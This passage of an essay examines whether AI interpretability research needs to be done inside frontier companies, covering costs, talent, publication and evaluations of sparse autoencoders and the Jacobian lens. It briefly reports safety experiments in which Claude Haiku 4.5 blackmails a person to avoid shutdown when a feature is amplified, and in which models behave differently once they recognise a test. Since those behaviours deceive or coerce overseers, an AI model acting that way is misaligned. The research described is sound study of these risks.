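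Anthropic's team met similar problems. An appendix to *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists each person's contributions, and many of them are engineering. Some people split the autoencoder across GPUs, others built a system to manage long chains of jobs on the cluster, and others made it possible to browse millions of features. Several worked on shuffling the activations, because an autoencoder should not see its data in the order the text was written. According to Strad, a recent graduate who summarised a recorded discussion among the team, the data eventually reached petabytes (thousands of terabytes), and shuffling became such a bottleneck that the researchers stopped to redesign it.

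The paper has 26 authors, and its acknowledgments also include the teams that trained Sonnet and maintained the cluster. OpenAI's paper has nine authors. So the work did not require a large team, but it did require the skills that companies use to train language models, and in 2024 most people with those skills worked at the companies. This is the strongest evidence for the third premise.

Some of that advantage has since disappeared. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues published Anthropic's improved training recipe in *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques* as a starting point for outside groups. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how Goodfire's engineers recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open-weight model, on eight GPUs. They recorded at points where the GPUs already share their results, so they didn't have to write code to reassemble the pieces.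 Goodfire is also a company, but it doesn't train frontier models, and it built this on free software.

Even the companies lacked the computing power to do everything they wanted. OpenAI's team ran short and had to stop training its largest autoencoder while it was still improving. Anthropic's team thought it had probably missed most of the features in Sonnet's middle layer, and that the full number might be orders of magnitude larger. It estimated that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had, and called for far more efficient methods. If that estimate was right, no company's budget would have been enough to find every feature with the existing methods.

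### What an institute would have cost

Anthropic's accounts show how much money a frontier company now handles. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, and then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026). It still made an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 (Almazora, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, 2026). Its computing bill stood at $518 billion in September. By late October, Mowshowitz put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

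Public funding for interpretability is on a smaller scale. NSF, the US National Science Foundation, announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that runs outsiders' experiments on large open-weight models. The grant runs from May 2024 to April 2028 and averages $2.25 million a year. The money arrives in stages, and the award record in HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* shows $1.6 million at the start and $6.2 million by August 2025. It has to cover the computing service, the software and a national training programme for researchers. NSF's $35 million centre for shared AI computing is larger, but it serves every field that uses AI.

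Philanthropists have filled some of the gap. On the outside team of 2023, one author had a grant from the Long Term Future Fund, another had one from Open Philanthropy, and a third had help from the MATS programme, which the charity AI Safety Support paid for. This was enough for five people and some borrowed GPUs, but the team could hardly have planned a year of work on a 512-GPU cluster.

Whether only a company could have afforded the research depends on what an interpretability team costs, not on the gap between $9 million and $800 billion. Nearly all of Anthropic's computing presumably goes to training Claude and serving it to customers.

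An institute with 26 staff, as many people as wrote the Sonnet paper, would have spent $13 million a year on them if each cost $500,000 including overheads. Another $7 million for computing, enough for dozens of runs like the one above or only a few if they were badly managed, would have brought its budget to $20 million a year. The grant to Northeastern would have funded this institute for about five months, while the $124 million that Anthropic raised from Jaan Tallinn and others in its first funding round, in 2021, would have funded it for six years.

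These numbers are rough, and the salaries might be too low to hire people whom OpenAI also wants. The numbers also leave out the cost of a model to study. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, came out in July 2024, two months after Anthropic's paper on Sonnet. An institute with trained staff and a cluster could have tested the method on it that year. Before then, the institute would have had to use smaller models, train its own, or persuade a company to share one.

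The premise is half right. Universities could not have done this work on the grants they had, but a rich enough institute probably could have done it a little later and on a different model. Private funders did put up that much money in 2021, although they gave it to a company that expected to sell products.

Some people proposed a joint effort instead. In the discussion under *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, one reader compared the task to the Human Genome Project, which was too expensive for any single group, and suggested that Bau's lab at Northeastern could lead something similar, but admitted that collaborating is hard. A joint effort would also have been slow, because interpretability researchers had no agreed endpoint like the genome project's and were still arguing about whether features were the right thing to list.

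### Cheaper methods

The case for large budgets depends on expensive methods being worth their cost. Stephen Casper argued in *EIS XIII* (2024) that Anthropic's autoencoders had not yet proved more useful in practice than simpler baselines, and later tests provided some support for his argument.

Finding a steering direction takes far less computation than the large autoencoder, which took 8 × 10²² calculations. With activations of width 10,000, it takes two runs of the model, on a pair of contrasting prompts, and 10,000 subtractions. According to Google DeepMind, a direction of this kind still worked best in Anthropic's honeypot experiment. The Goodfire researchers who studied single neurons in Qwen didn't use an autoencoder, since anyone with a model's weights already has its neurons.

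Templeton and colleagues give the best reply to this. A researcher has to choose a target before building a steering direction, whereas an autoencoder learns features without anyone deciding what to look for. That can matter in an audit, where the worrying behaviour may be one nobody has thought of. Anthropic's researchers found fakery features in Sonnet 4.5 by ranking its features, and they might never have written a pair of prompts to look for them. Still, a researcher could rank neurons in the same way without training anything, and if most neurons do have one main function, as Cammarata estimates, there is much less reason to pay for an autoencoder.

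If cheap methods are usually good enough, the third premise is much weaker, because a researcher with a few GPUs could use them. But cheap methods need access to a model's activations, just as expensive ones do. A lab with little money could afford to steer Claude, for example, but it would need Anthropic to give it that access.

### Who moves, and where

Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the outside paper in September 2023, was also an author of Anthropic's Sonnet paper in May 2024. According to its appendix, Cunningham checked that the method would work on Sonnet's residual stream, the running total of what each layer adds to the activations. In its 2023 paper, Anthropic had worked on neurons, while the outside team had worked mainly on the residual stream, so the company seems to have gained some useful experience by hiring Cunningham.

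Similarly, the first author of OpenAI's paper, Leo Gao, had earlier been first author of the paper on the Pile, a public collection of text that both of the 2023 teams used. In at least these two cases, people who had built things in the open later used their skills on a company's private model.

Universities are also losing people. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving academic posts, including at their own universities, Stanford and Texas. Neither works on interpretability, and they give impressions rather than a count. They argue for staying because society may lose the expertise to govern what the labs build if professors and students all go to work there.

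That argument applies especially to interpretability, because a government deciding whether to believe a company's account of its model's internals needs advisers who understand the methods and don't own the company's shares. Academics also train new researchers. If a professor who trains one a year leaves for a company ten years before retiring, the field loses ten future researchers unless someone else trains them. The professor would have to accomplish much more at the company to make up for that.

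Staying outside the companies has drawbacks too, as Chandar and Frazier acknowledge. They cite OpenAI's figure that its median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour, using models months ahead of those available to the public. Company researchers get the best agents first, but a small outside interpretability team can now rent agents to write much of the code that once required several engineers. Publicly available agents are good enough that Goodfire used them to run experiments on single neurons. The shortage of engineering skill outside the companies has probably eased since 2024, but the shortage of GPUs remains.

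Training programmes let people enter the field without first getting a company job or a doctorate. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and its participants have contributed to the first autoencoder paper and to the later work on models that recognise tests. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays outside researchers to work with mentors from the company for some months. Shone and Dunlap did their study of neurons through an Anthropic fellowship, using Meta's Llama rather than Claude. So a company can fund and advise researchers without giving them access to its own models or hiring them permanently.

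These programmes enlarge the field, but they may also help companies find people to hire. Cunningham went from MATS to Anthropic in less than a year. A fellowship run by a company is an even more direct route into that company, which also chooses the fellows.

### Does company hiring cause the shortage?

Against the third premise, a sceptic could argue that companies help cause the lack of skilled people and large projects outside, which they cite as a reason to do the research inside. They hire the people who might have run those projects, which weakens outside research and makes the next person more likely to join a company. On this view, academic labs lagged far behind in 2021, as Olah observed, partly because companies had already hired such people.

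This argument clearly has some merit. Companies bid up salaries, and a university can't match them with a grant of $2.25 million a year that also has to pay for computers. Anthropic's founders made company work more attractive by creating well-paid jobs in interpretability. If they had put the same researchers in an institute, a student in 2023 could have worked with them without joining a company that sells AI.

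However, companies would have bought GPUs to train models even if they had hired no interpretability researchers, so that hiring did not create the shortage of computing power. Demand from training also explains some of the shortage of people, since an engineer who can split a network across 512 GPUs is valuable to anyone who trains large models. An institute would have had to bid against Google and OpenAI for that engineer even if neither had an interpretability team.

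Company jobs probably also attract people who would otherwise have worked outside the field. The growth in submissions to the field's workshop suggests that many newcomers are joining, even after allowing for papers written by AI. Some people later leave the companies and take what they learned with them, as researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did when they went to Goodfire, a startup. Few seem to have returned to universities, where they would most benefit the next generation of researchers.

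Outside work on autoencoders continued after Cunningham left for Anthropic. In 2024 Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey published a way to correct shrinkage, and Logan Riggs published a change to the penalty. Sharkey and Riggs had both co-written the original outside paper. Anthropic's Sonnet paper cites both pieces of work from 2024. Anthropic's own team had tried a different penalty to fix shrinkage and found that it made the features harder to interpret.

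## Secrecy, publication and outside checking

Sharkey, Riggs and Anthropic's team could learn from one another's work on shrinkage because they all published it. The fourth of the six premises is that such publication is normal, and that enough of what companies learn becomes public for other people to check and reuse it. If too little does, a company team can learn a great deal about neural networks without the rest of the field learning much.

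### Four different complaints

People who call company research secretive may mean that a company withholds results, publishes them without peer review, gets them from a model nobody else can examine, or has an interest in the answer. Solving one of these problems often leaves the others unsolved.

Few examples of withheld results are known, because outsiders rarely hear about them. Sometimes we can infer from a policy or a contract that a company probably withholds results. For example, Anthropic generally does not publish work on making models more capable, and what Goodfire learns inside OpenAI is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers.

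Interpretability researchers often publish without peer review and are mostly open about it. Anthropic's interpretability team posts short notes called *Circuits Updates*, and asks readers to "treat these results like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts" at a lab meeting. Google DeepMind has published similar notes, inspired by Anthropic's, on work that fell short of its standard for a paper, including replications and negative results. Few journals would publish a small failed experiment, so without these notes most outsiders would never hear of it. But people who find a result through a citation elsewhere may not see Anthropic's request for caution.

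One of these notes also illustrates the problem of the closed model. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, wanted to know which of several similar-looking features affects a model's answer. For each feature, they listed the later features it connects to most strongly. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five features and asked it to pick the one in each group that would change an answer. Its score, where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, improved from 0.446 with the usual descriptions alone to 0.355 when it could also see the lists.

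They then tried the idea on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a scenario where it can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Haiku usually recognises that it is being tested and refuses. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections suggesting that the model would act on it. Strengthening that feature made Haiku blackmail the person, while strengthening the others had no effect. Anyone could try the ranking method on an open-weight model, but repeating the blackmail result would require access to Haiku's internals and Anthropic's features. Peer reviewers wouldn't have that access either, so they couldn't do much to check the result.

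Anthropic's own researchers examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and they had an interest in the answer because Anthropic earns money when people use the model. That doesn't make their findings wrong, and academics have interests too. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of steering methods by a group mostly at Stanford, ranked a method of the group's own first among the steering methods. The difference is that the group released its data and tested models that are free to download, so a sceptic can rerun the comparison.

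### Reasons to keep quiet

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan set out the safety case for withholding some results in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023). Someone who understands why a network works well may see how to build a better one, so a finding could speed up AI development more than it helps to make AI safe. Induction heads show how this might happen, because the designers of H3, an alternative to the usual design for language models, tested their ideas on a small task based on what induction heads do. Hobbhahn and Chan thought no single rule would fit every case, and recommended showing the riskiest work to a few trusted people and organisations first and widely publishing work with little potential to speed up AI development in this way.

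The advice to keep findings secret if they could improve language models works less well for a company than for an institute. If Anthropic's interpretability team keeps such a finding in-house, the colleagues who train the next Claude can still use it, so secrecy slows Anthropic's rivals but not Anthropic. An institute that trains no frontier models could keep the same finding from all frontier developers. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Researchers believed for years that most neurons in language models were hopeless to interpret, and changed their minds only after other people ran experiments on open models.

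Dario Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) implies a commercial reason for withholding research. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage", especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more in it themselves. He meant this to encourage research, and in the same essay he invited academics into the field, saying that much of the work doesn't need huge computing power. But the advantage is unique only while rivals lack it, since a bank that must explain why it refused a loan has less reason to pay Anthropic for explanations if every supplier can produce them.

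Companies also gain from publishing, because it attracts recruits and outsiders improve the methods for free. Anthropic seems to have found these benefits worthwhile, since it has released some of its methods, but we can't assess the ones it hasn't released.

In the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues warned of a related danger, that interpretability can centralise knowledge of models. Publishing a method only partly prevents this, because if only Anthropic can read Claude's activations, knowledge of Claude stays with the company even when everybody knows the method.

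### What the companies give away

The most valuable releases spare outsiders work that takes a lot of computing power. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. Making them took more than a fifth as much computing power as training GPT-3, and a university group was unlikely to use that much on a resource for other people. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. It also contains transcoders, which imitate the computation done by part of a network, whereas autoencoders only reconstruct activations.

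Anthropic does not release its models' weights, but in May 2025 it released code for circuit-tracing tools, which produce a graph of the features that contributed to an answer and the links between them. Researchers can use the tools on open-weight models, and Neuronpedia lets people explore the graphs in a browser.

Gemma Scope also let researchers who doubted the claims about autoencoders test a large set trained by a company's own experts. Nobody could then dismiss poor results by saying that the sceptics had trained the autoencoders badly.

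### Testing the autoencoders

Wu and colleagues compared Gemma Scope's autoencoders with simpler methods for detecting a concept and steering a model towards it. They used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the public list of Gemma Scope features. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

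In the detection test, each method scored new passages for the presence of the concept. The measure, called AUROC, is the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, each method tried to work the concept into the model's answer to an ordinary request. A language model graded the answer from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, for dealing with the request and for fluency. The overall mark is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

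mark = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0, so a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge scores 0 if the user asked for a recipe and didn't get one.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking a model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
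| ReFT-r1, the group's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its public label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is the contrasting-prompts method with activations averaged over many examples on each side. It beat the autoencoders at both tasks and takes almost no compute. For steering, no method beat telling the model to mention the concept.

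The detection scores are somewhat suspect, since a program that only counts words did nearly as well as the better of the two autoencoder methods. The steering scores depend on the public labels, which an automated system wrote. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss broader ideas, so a good feature with a bad label would have failed the test.

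Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, also academics, followed up this weakness in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), which distinguished features that respond to a concept in the input from features that push the model to write about it. Only the second group steers well, and researchers can't tell which group a feature belongs to from a label based on what activates it.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, through Gemma 2 and matched each feature to the user-assigned tags, such as "baseball", on the posts that activated it. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several sites, the autoencoders then steered about as well as LoRA had in the original study, though still worse than prompting.

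This is a real improvement, but Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. They showed that a well-chosen feature can steer a model, but a researcher usually starts with a concept, and there may be no good feature for it. They also found that the AI grader had given 0 to some answers that plainly matched the concept, so some scores in both studies may be too low.

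Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested detection more rigorously in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained five ordinary kinds of probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and other probes on only the autoencoder features that differed most between yes and no examples.

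For each task, the comparison selected the best probe on one set of examples and measured it on another, as a working researcher would. This was done once with the autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. Selecting on the final test set would have favored the side with more candidates, which has more chances to score well by chance. The autoencoder probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it slightly lowered average performance.

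Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that ought to favour interpretable features. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer far more common than the other, and mislabelled up to half of the training examples. On average, autoencoders gave no advantage in any of these conditions. When the test material differed from the training material, for example because the sentences had been translated into another language, the autoencoder probes often performed worse than an ordinary probe. The paper was peer reviewed and appeared at ICML in 2025, whereas most of the claims it tested had not been peer reviewed.

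A third group, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), tested whether the usual measures of a good autoencoder measure what people think they do. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they replaced the weights of EleutherAI's Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers, erasing everything the models had learned. They trained autoencoders on both the random models and the real ones, and had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a description, they highlighted words that activated the feature in some texts and words that didn't in others, then checked whether a language model with only the description could tell which highlights were correct.

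In many settings the features of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained models. As a control, the group fed a trained model random numbers in place of words, and the scores fell close to chance. The measure can therefore detect complete nonsense, but apparently not whether a network has learned anything. Anthropic had made the same comparison in 2023 on its one-layer model and found that the scores differed between the random and trained versions. Heap and colleagues also found a clear gap in the smallest Pythia model, but it narrowed as the models grew. A team working only on tiny models would have missed the narrowing.

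The autoencoders found different features in random and trained networks, however. In a random network, most features respond to one or a few particular tokens, and they don't become more abstract in later layers as they do in a trained network. The study therefore doesn't cast doubt on the best features of Claude 3 Sonnet, but it does mean that a high average score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found anything a model learned.

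All three groups worked on models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Someone at Anthropic could reply that autoencoders do better on Claude, and no outsider could check that claim.

### Google DeepMind's own bad news

Google DeepMind had as large a stake in autoencoders as anyone. Scaling them up had been one of the two main goals of its mechanistic interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope. In March 2025 the team reported that autoencoders had failed an important test and that it was giving research on them lower priority.

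Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak, text that tricks a model into complying. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected a probe built on a few clear concepts to work better on new data because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

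Instead, an ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, and a single autoencoder feature did much worse. Combinations of around 20 features did well on familiar material but worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Even an ordinary probe scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts when the team trained it on the autoencoder's copy of the activations, so the copying must have discarded relevant information.

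The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the best features for separating harmless prompts from harmful ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this before running the main comparison, so the ordinary probe benefited from the correction.

Sam Marks, of Anthropic, publicly disputed the conclusion. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better probes, because a classifier built on a few sensible concepts isn't guaranteed to generalise better. If an ordinary probe is good enough for a task, Marks suggested, the task may not have needed interpretability, which would count against the field in general rather than autoencoders in particular. The Google DeepMind side replied that the decision rested on several failed applications and on known defects of the method, and that detecting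 harmful intent is a task people care about. Marks agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a network had reason to be disappointed.

This episode counts against the idea that companies publish only good news. Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from its own tools, and employees of two competitors then argued publicly about the reasons. Anthropic has made similar admissions, writing that even a short transcript can activate thousands to millions of features, many of them about dull matters such as syntax.

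Google DeepMind researchers were also among the critics. Rajamanoharan and Nanda are two of the five authors on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, so that paper isn't a purely outside test. Still, Google doesn't sell autoencoders, and admitting that a research method disappoints does it little harm. Admitting that Gemini deceives its users would do much more harm, so a company's candour about its methods is only weak evidence that it would be candid about its products.

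### The Jacobian lens

The best example of work passing back and forth between a company and outside researchers began with an Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), about concepts that a model is using but hasn't written down. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* page gives a simple case. A model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has must get from webs to spiders before it can answer "eight". The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so a researcher would like to find the concept in the model's processing between the two.

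An older tool, the logit lens, takes the activations from a middle layer and applies the model's last step to them, the one that turns activations into a score for every possible token. This assumes that the middle layers represent concepts in the same way as the last one, which is often false in the early layers. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, adds a translation:

scores = W · norm(J h)

Here h stands for the activations, J translates them into the terms of the final layer, norm rescales the result, and W is the model's last step. To find J, researchers measure how a tiny change in h alters the final layer, both at the same word and at later ones. Suppose each layer held only one number. If raising h by 0.01 raised the final number by 0.02 in one text and by 0.04 in another, the slopes would be 2 and 4, and J would be their average, 3. In a real model, J is a large table of such averages,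 which Anthropic calculated across a thousand texts. Averaging picks out what an activation generally makes the model likely to say, regardless of what the model says in any one text.

The team found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens output during safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing those concepts sometimes made the model behave maliciously, much as the earlier steering experiments had.

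Anthropic invited specialists to comment on this paper rather than sending it to a journal and waiting, and published their comments in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discussed the paper several times with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in late May and early June 2026, while it was still changing. They asked for more evidence on some points, including whether a concept enters the model's "workspace" all at once, as they believe happens in the brain. The team added an analysis in which the early layers represented ambiguous evidence as ambiguous and the later ones quickly settled on one reading.

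Many journal referees get less than that. But Anthropic chose the reviewers, and Dehaene and Naccache had helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the paper. They called the finding, which fits their theory, a landmark.

Anthropic also asked Neel Nanda, who leads a competitor's team, for a review and gave him an early draft. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) describes reproducing several of the results with two MATS scholars, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using 25 short texts instead of a thousand. A rough version for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight GPUs, which many universities could afford.

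Nanda thought the lens was useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them. He was wary of the experiments that suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, because stopping it from writing "this is a test" could change what it does next even if the lens had detected nothing deeper. This is a serious doubt about one of the paper's most striking safety claims, and settling it for Sonnet 4.5 would require experiments on that model.

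Other people could test the method because Anthropic had released the code. *Jacobian Lens*, a public collection, offers ready-made lenses for particular models under a permissive licence. Outside tests gave mixed results. A commenter on Nanda's review tried to detect when a small Qwen model was secretly following a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a method based on word counts scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the threshold the commenter had set beforehand. *J-Lens*, an account of a failed replication on GPT-2, reports that the new lens did worse than the old one in all 11 layers tested, even with 150 texts instead of the original 30. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the failure may be due more to the model's size than to the lens.

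The most useful response was *R-Lens*, which improved the method. Anthropic had found that the lens produced mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model, and had concluded that coherent content appears only after those layers. *R-Lens* suggested that the lens itself caused some of the noise. Calculating J means working backwards from the last layer, and small errors build up on the way, so they are largest in the earliest layers. The R-lens treats some troublesome parts of the calculation as constants, which limits the errors and adds almost no computation.

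Given "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" in the second layer, while the J-lens doesn't show it until layer 14. Removing the R-lens's direction for such a concept from the activations usually hurt the model's answers much more than removing the J-lens's direction, so the R-lens's directions seem to matter more to the computation. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models and the largest advantage on the biggest one tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). At least in these open models, then, the early layers looked empty partly because the J-lens missed concepts that were there.

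Anthropic took up the correction. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens, which Kola Ayonrinde developed on the company's fellowship programme. It uses the R-lens's method of calculation and also addresses a separate problem: some words in the thousand texts give very noisy measurements, but the original lens counted all words equally. The J++ lens sorts the activations into groups, calculates a J for each group and learns how much weight to give each, which mostly means ignoring the noisy groups. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code, the lenses and a demonstration on Qwen.

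All this happened within months, without a journal, and everything needed to repeat the work on open models is public. The fourth premise has held up well for methods, and Anthropic got a better tool by publishing. Findings about a company's own model are harder to check. Other researchers can show that the lens works on Qwen, which makes the results on Sonnet 4.5 more believable, but they still have to rely on Anthropic's account of what it saw there.

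### Three dismissals at OpenAI

When outsiders can't repeat an experiment, they depend more on employees who are willing to speak up. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

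The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Nobody has suggested that OpenAI was suppressing an interpretability result, so the case is not evidence about the quality of such research inside companies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the policies and the messages. A company is entitled to protect confidential information, and an employee can break a reasonable rule for a good reason. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its remaining researchers now know that a dispute over how to talk to an evaluator can end in dismissal, and those who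 are unsure what they may share will probably say less. Anthropic's agreement with METR addresses this problem by giving employees permission in advance to share confidential information with METR's staff.

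## Who chooses the questions

The fifth premise is that housing interpretability research in companies does not steer the field towards worse questions. Critics say that a few company teams choose the topics, that most other researchers follow them, and that useful lines of work go unstudied as a result.

The charge holds only if Anthropic chose a bad topic and other researchers followed. If nobody followed, only Anthropic would lose, and if the topic were good, the field would gain from following it.

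### Following a result or following a name

A university group might take up a new method a month after Anthropic publishes a paper on it. The group may have found the result convincing, which is how science is supposed to work, or it may expect students, reviewers and funders to be interested in anything Anthropic does. Even its members might not know which reason mattered more.

Some situations help to tell the two apart. When a company and an outside group publish similar results at about the same time, researchers who care only about the results should pay attention to both papers. As evidence against a method builds up, they should drop it gradually, without waiting for a company to do so first. Supporting the charge also requires examples of neglected topics that later turned out to be useful, because researchers in every field neglect most topics, usually for good reason.

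Studies of AI research as a whole give the charge some support. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) measured the variety of topics in AI preprints and found that it grew as deep learning spread, then levelled off and perhaps began to fall. Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities, concentrating on language, vision, information retrieval and the hardware for large models, and doing less on health and ethics. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) describes industry as pushing research towards a few themes, but relies on earlier studies for this. Neither study is about interpretability, and companies can focus on a few topics without narrowing what others study.

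Mechanistic interpretability does not seem to have grown at the expense of similar topics. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on it at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth, and found no similar topic shrinking as it grew. But the count doesn't show whether the 100 papers all asked much the same question.

### The complaint about reinvention

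Saphra and Wiegreffe collect several social media posts in which academics complain that mechanistic researchers reinvent old work. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov complained that a new paper on reading and controlling models' representations had failed to engage with about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas, another academic, joked that it was once again the time of year when everyone reinvents probing.

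Stephen Casper made the case at length in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, part of a 2023 series. Casper had helped write a survey of interpretability with 21 subsections on different kinds of work. Only one was about circuits, and the AI safety community had produced a significant part of the work in only four. Yet Casper often heard people in that community advise newcomers to start a project and not spend much time reading.

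Casper's main example was superposition. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues studied how networks mix concepts across their neurons, which they called "entanglement", and a large literature followed. In 2016 another academic group called words with several meanings "polysemous" and used "superposition" for the way a model represents them. Olah and colleagues wrote about neurons with several meanings in 2017 and 2020 but barely discussed the work on entanglement. Casper thought Anthropic's 2022 paper on superposition did much better. By then, though, two groups were studying closely related problems under different names, so a student who searched for one term could easily miss many of the relevant papers.

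Some readers thought Casper had overstated the case. One replied that reinventing and reframing ideas can be valuable in itself. Another objected to his description of circuit research as a kind of program synthesis (automatically writing programs to fit a specification) and pointed out that scientists have often solved real problems with theories they first worked out on toy problems.

The duplication was real, but it is weak evidence against housing research in companies. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, co-wrote the paper Belinkov criticised. Casper was criticising a whole community held together by friendships and an online forum. Saphra and Wiegreffe divide researchers into two camps by how they entered the field and whom they know, not by who employs them. These researchers would probably have had the same friends and overlooked the same papers if they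 had worked at an independent institute.

Neel Nanda criticized academic interpretability in an early forum comment, written when mechanistic papers were only starting to reach conferences. He had rarely found it interesting or useful, although he admitted that he hadn't read widely. He thought much of it judged explanations by whether people rated them as helpful, which reveals little about what the model computes. He said other work relied too heavily on neat abstractions such as syntax trees. He also allowed that the work might be great and that he was "just being a chauvinist".

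In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts gives examples that Nanda's description leaves out. He recalls that in 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of explaining an image classifier to build the best one of its time. He also mentions causal abstraction, a theory for testing whether a simple model correctly describes what a network does, which led to better ways of steering language models. Potts worked on that theory, so he is partly defending his own group's record. But his examples answer the suggestion that academics hadn't produced anything useful.

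### How sparse autoencoders spread

Sparse autoencoders are the best test of whether researchers follow results or the reputation of whoever publishes them, because an outside group and Anthropic published on them within weeks of each other in 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that mechanistic researchers often focus on Anthropic's work, and they credit the company's paper with inspiring a "flurry" of further work. At least five of the eleven follow-ups they list came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also cite academic work on sparse representations of language going back to 2018, which had not inspired a comparable response.

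That may reflect prestige, but Anthropic trained on far more data than the outside group and examined its features much more thoroughly. A reader who knew nothing about either team might still have found Anthropic's paper more convincing. Anthropic also had Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration that only the owner of a popular chatbot could give.

*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, by a researcher who writes as agarriga, attributes much of the popularity of sparse autoencoders to Nanda's charisma and the number of excited young people he was mentoring. If that is right, many newcomers worked on autoencoders because their supervisor did, which is also common at universities. But Nanda also ran a team at Google DeepMind and could pass the company's interests on to students outside it.

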